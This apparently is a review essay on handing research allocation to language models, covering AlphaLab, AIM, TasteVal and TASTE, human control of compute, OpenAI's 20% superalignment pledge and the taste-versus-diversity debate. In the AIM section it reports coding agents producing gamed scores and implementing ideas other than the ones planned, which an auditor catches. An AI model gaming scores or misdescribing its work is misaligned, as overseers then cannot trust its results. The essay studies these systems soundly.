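In *AlphaLab*, a model plans the experiments and ordinary code schedules them. The planning agent, called the Strategist, regularly reads the ranking of results, a written debrief on each recent experiment, and a "playbook" of lessons learned. It then proposes new experiments, cancels queued ones that no longer look worthwhile, and updates the playbook. A Python program called the Dispatcher assigns work in a fixed order. Repairs to failed experiments come first, because they can keep GPU time already used from being wasted, followed by analysis of finished experiments and then code for new ones.

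In one test, AlphaLab had 50 experiments to find the best way to train a small language model in 20 minutes. Its main run with GPT-5.2 reached 0.970 bits per byte (lower is better). A greedy loop modelled on autoresearch, also using GPT-5.2 and 50 experiments, reached 1.020.

That comparison overstates AlphaLab's advantage. Five runs of its experimental phase, including the main one, scored between 0.964 and 1.020. Their average of 0.994 halves the lead over the single greedy run. AlphaLab also spent about $150 on model calls, compared with $50 for the greedy loop. A run without the playbook scored 0.994, the same as the average with it, so these results provide no evidence that the playbook helped.

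Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the score to 0.758, a far bigger change. Better planning can't explain all of the improvement, because the same model also wrote the code, and 38% of GPT-5.2's experiments had failed.

### AIM's queue of ideas

Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a Google system that gives nearly every allocation decision to a language model. Each round of AIM (Agentic Idea Manager) goes like this:

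1. Sort all the ideas so far into clusters, which are roughly directions. Rank the clusters, and rank the untested ideas within each one.
2. For each parallel branch, decide whether to explore or exploit when choosing the cluster, and again when choosing the idea. Then make both choices.
3. Have a coding agent implement and test the chosen ideas.
4. Audit the results. Discard trivial solutions and gamed scores. If the code carries out a different idea from the planned one, rewrite the idea's description so that the score counts for what the agent actually tested.
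5. Add new ideas to the pool, and decide how many branches to run next. Running many at once tests more ideas, while running few leaves more rounds in which to learn from results.

In one round of a task about selecting training data, AIM had 33 ideas in four clusters. It sent two branches to the top-ranked cluster. One exploited the cluster's top-ranked idea, which scored 0.119. The other explored an idea ranked fifth of six, which scored 0.377 and tied the best result so far. This is only one round, but it shows why an allocator shouldn't rely entirely on a model's ranking.

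Choi and colleagues compared AIM with other systems on ten AutoLab tasks, using the same language model throughout. On five tasks about making code faster, AIM averaged 67.0% and the strongest alternative, ScientistOne, 65.4%. On five longer tasks, the averages were 55.8% and 50.9%. The table leaves out one of the longer tasks, which AdaEvolve and AIRA couldn't handle because it required several output files.

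| System | How it chooses what to develop | Faster code, five tasks (%) | Selecting training data (%) | GPU programming, three tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Language model | 67.0 | 61.8 | 52.0 |
| ScientistOne | Keeps the best ideas each round | 65.4 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| AdaEvolve | Evolutionary formula | 63.3 | 82.7 | 32.2 |
| AIRA | Tree search | 61.7 | 38.4 | 43.5 |

ScientistOne is the fairest comparison for AIM, which borrowed ScientistOne's coding agent and its way of generating ideas. About two-thirds of AIM's lead on the longer tasks comes from one task, selecting training data, where AdaEvolve's formula beat both systems by a wide margin. Choi and colleagues suspect that this task mainly rewards steady refinement of a single recipe, which is what AdaEvolve does.

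Their theory suggests when managing ideas should be worthwhile. If $G$ of $K$ directions are competitive and nobody knows which, a search has at least a $1-\delta$ chance of finding one if it covers

$$\frac{K}{G}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

different directions. When one direction in 20 is competitive, that means about 14 directions for an even chance and 46 for a 90% chance. A system that deliberately picks distinct ideas can reach those numbers sooner than one that keeps editing the same program. When most directions are about equally good, the choice between them matters little and the budget is better spent on refining the code.

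Choi and colleagues also tested AIM with parts removed on one of the tasks, where the full system scored 90.5%. The score fell by 4.6 points without the clusters and rankings, by 2.9 without the auditor, and by only 1.3 without the explicit decisions to explore or exploit. Organising the evidence therefore seems to have mattered more than labelling the choices.

### TasteVal: models against human experts

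*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and people choose experiments. The October benchmark has eight machine-learning tasks, including selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every participant, implements the experiments, so the test measures judgement rather than coding skill.

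The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one GPU. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

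Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert.

Models have improved much faster in efficiency than in the quality of their final results. The leading models' efficiency multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

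Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a habit that leaves an allocator very exposed to the winner's curse. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

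None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a known component.

The models' advantage may also depend on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and validation data on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant. The experts' results came from the version with scores, so the model would probably compare better than 0.54 under equal conditions.

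TasteVal tests only part of an allocator's job. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem in advance, so it tests what *TastyBench* calls "tactical taste", which is choosing how to pursue a problem rather than which problem to pursue. A model could abandon a method, but it couldn't decide that the whole problem was a poor use of 40 GPU-hours. Each participant also ran one experiment at a time, so none had to divide compute between parallel programmes.

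### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to testing that choice. They had Claude write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then revise their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points.

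The researchers had the advantage of discussing and revising their judgements, which *TASTE* acknowledges the models could not do. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which are more like a choice between research programmes.

The larger limitation is that the benchmark measures agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts' favourites might not have produced better research.

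### People still set the broad split

People make the decisions at the level of whole programmes. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its priorities, choose which lines of work to continue, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, though this probably understates their influence, since a major decision may take only a sentence. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

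Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and has to rank about 300 internal projects, according to the description of Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025).

The best argument for leaving this to people is that such projects have no common score. A formula can compare two methods for reducing sycophancy, but it can't measure how much sycophancy research is worth relative to a faster training method. Someone has to decide what the company is trying to achieve, and that person should be someone who can be held accountable for the decision. But people also respond to internal politics and commercial pressure, as OpenAI's best-known compute pledge shows.

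### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. A new Superalignment team would lead the work, though the company expected other teams to contribute. In effect, people set a minimum amount of compute for research that might not produce results soon.

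The company disbanded the team less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Most of the sources thought access got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, though one said the problems had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

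Nobody had defined how to count the 20%. One source told Kahn that it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The 20% was also a share of OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, so if the total had then quadrupled, that share would have been 5% of the new total.

OpenAI did not formally drop the commitment, but in August 2024 Altman described it more broadly, as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. OpenAI had originally announced the new effort as an addition to its work on the safety of current models, so counting that work makes the same percentage easier to reach.

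In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a Financial Times story from February 2026, Chen said that foundational research accounts for most of OpenAI's compute and investment. Chen was responding to complaints that original research had become difficult outside the central teams. Both could be true, because foundational research can include very large spending on a direction that already looks best. The share Chen described is therefore not the share spent on exploration.

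A laboratory that wants to preserve a minimum share of compute for speculative work would have to specify which work counts, in what unit the share is measured and over what period, and let someone outside the budget process check it.

### Taste or diversity in alignment research

Alignment researchers broadly agree that agents should take over more of the well-specified work, but they disagree about how much it matters who chooses the research directions.

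Wen and colleagues would assign people to the vaguer and riskier bets, which they think most need human judgement. But they doubt that research taste is essential. They write that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". They note that an elegant method may lose to a simple one, and that many of their agents' successes surprised them. They think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve without overfitting.

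The alignment researcher David Demitri Africa places the bottleneck elsewhere. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides the work into four categories:

| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical work | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a test for a particular behaviour | Rapid progress, perhaps slower in theory |
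| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold improvement, but no step change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which threats the field should study | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa argues that tasks are hard to automate when the output is hard to check, the task is poorly specified, feedback is slow, examples are scarce, or the work draws on many fields. Formalisation and strategic judgement have most of these problems. As execution gets cheaper, choosing a good direction becomes more valuable because more work follows from it. Africa therefore recommends that funders stop paying for implementation capacity and invest in researchers with good judgement.

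The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin, and the case about strategic judgement rests largely on how few people claim to have automated it. Africa also names developments that could prove the forecast wrong, such as better ways to check claims about alignment, or reasoning skills that transfer between domains.

Human judgement may not be a reliable alternative either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

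Part of the dispute depends on how many directions a team can test. Suppose 10% of directions would work, and a researcher with good taste can pick from a group where 20% would. With three trials, taste raises the chance of at least one success from 27% to 49%. With 50 trials, the chance is over 99% even without taste. Diversity can therefore replace taste when a team can run many trials and a reliable score identifies the winner. Wen and colleagues' problem met the first condition and came fairly close to meeting the second, while much of the work Africa has in mind meets neither.

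A direct test would start with a large pool of proposed directions. Experienced researchers and a language model would each pick the same number, and a third set of equal size would be drawn at random, restricted to dissimilar proposals. Identical teams of agents would pursue every chosen direction with equal compute, and the results would be scored on new evaluations. If the random set did as well as the researchers' picks, that would support Wen and colleagues' doubts about taste. If the researchers' picks clearly beat both other sets, especially when each set was small, that would support Africa. If the model's picks matched the researchers' and both beat the random set, that would suggest that taste matters but doesn't have to be human.

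Carrying out the proposals in TASTE would be a smaller version of this test and would show whether experts' preferences predict results at all. Neither experiment would settle the question for conceptual work, which has no final score. The best evidence for that work might be whether alignment researchers start using definitions and tests that agents devised on their own. Africa's 18 months end in September 2027.
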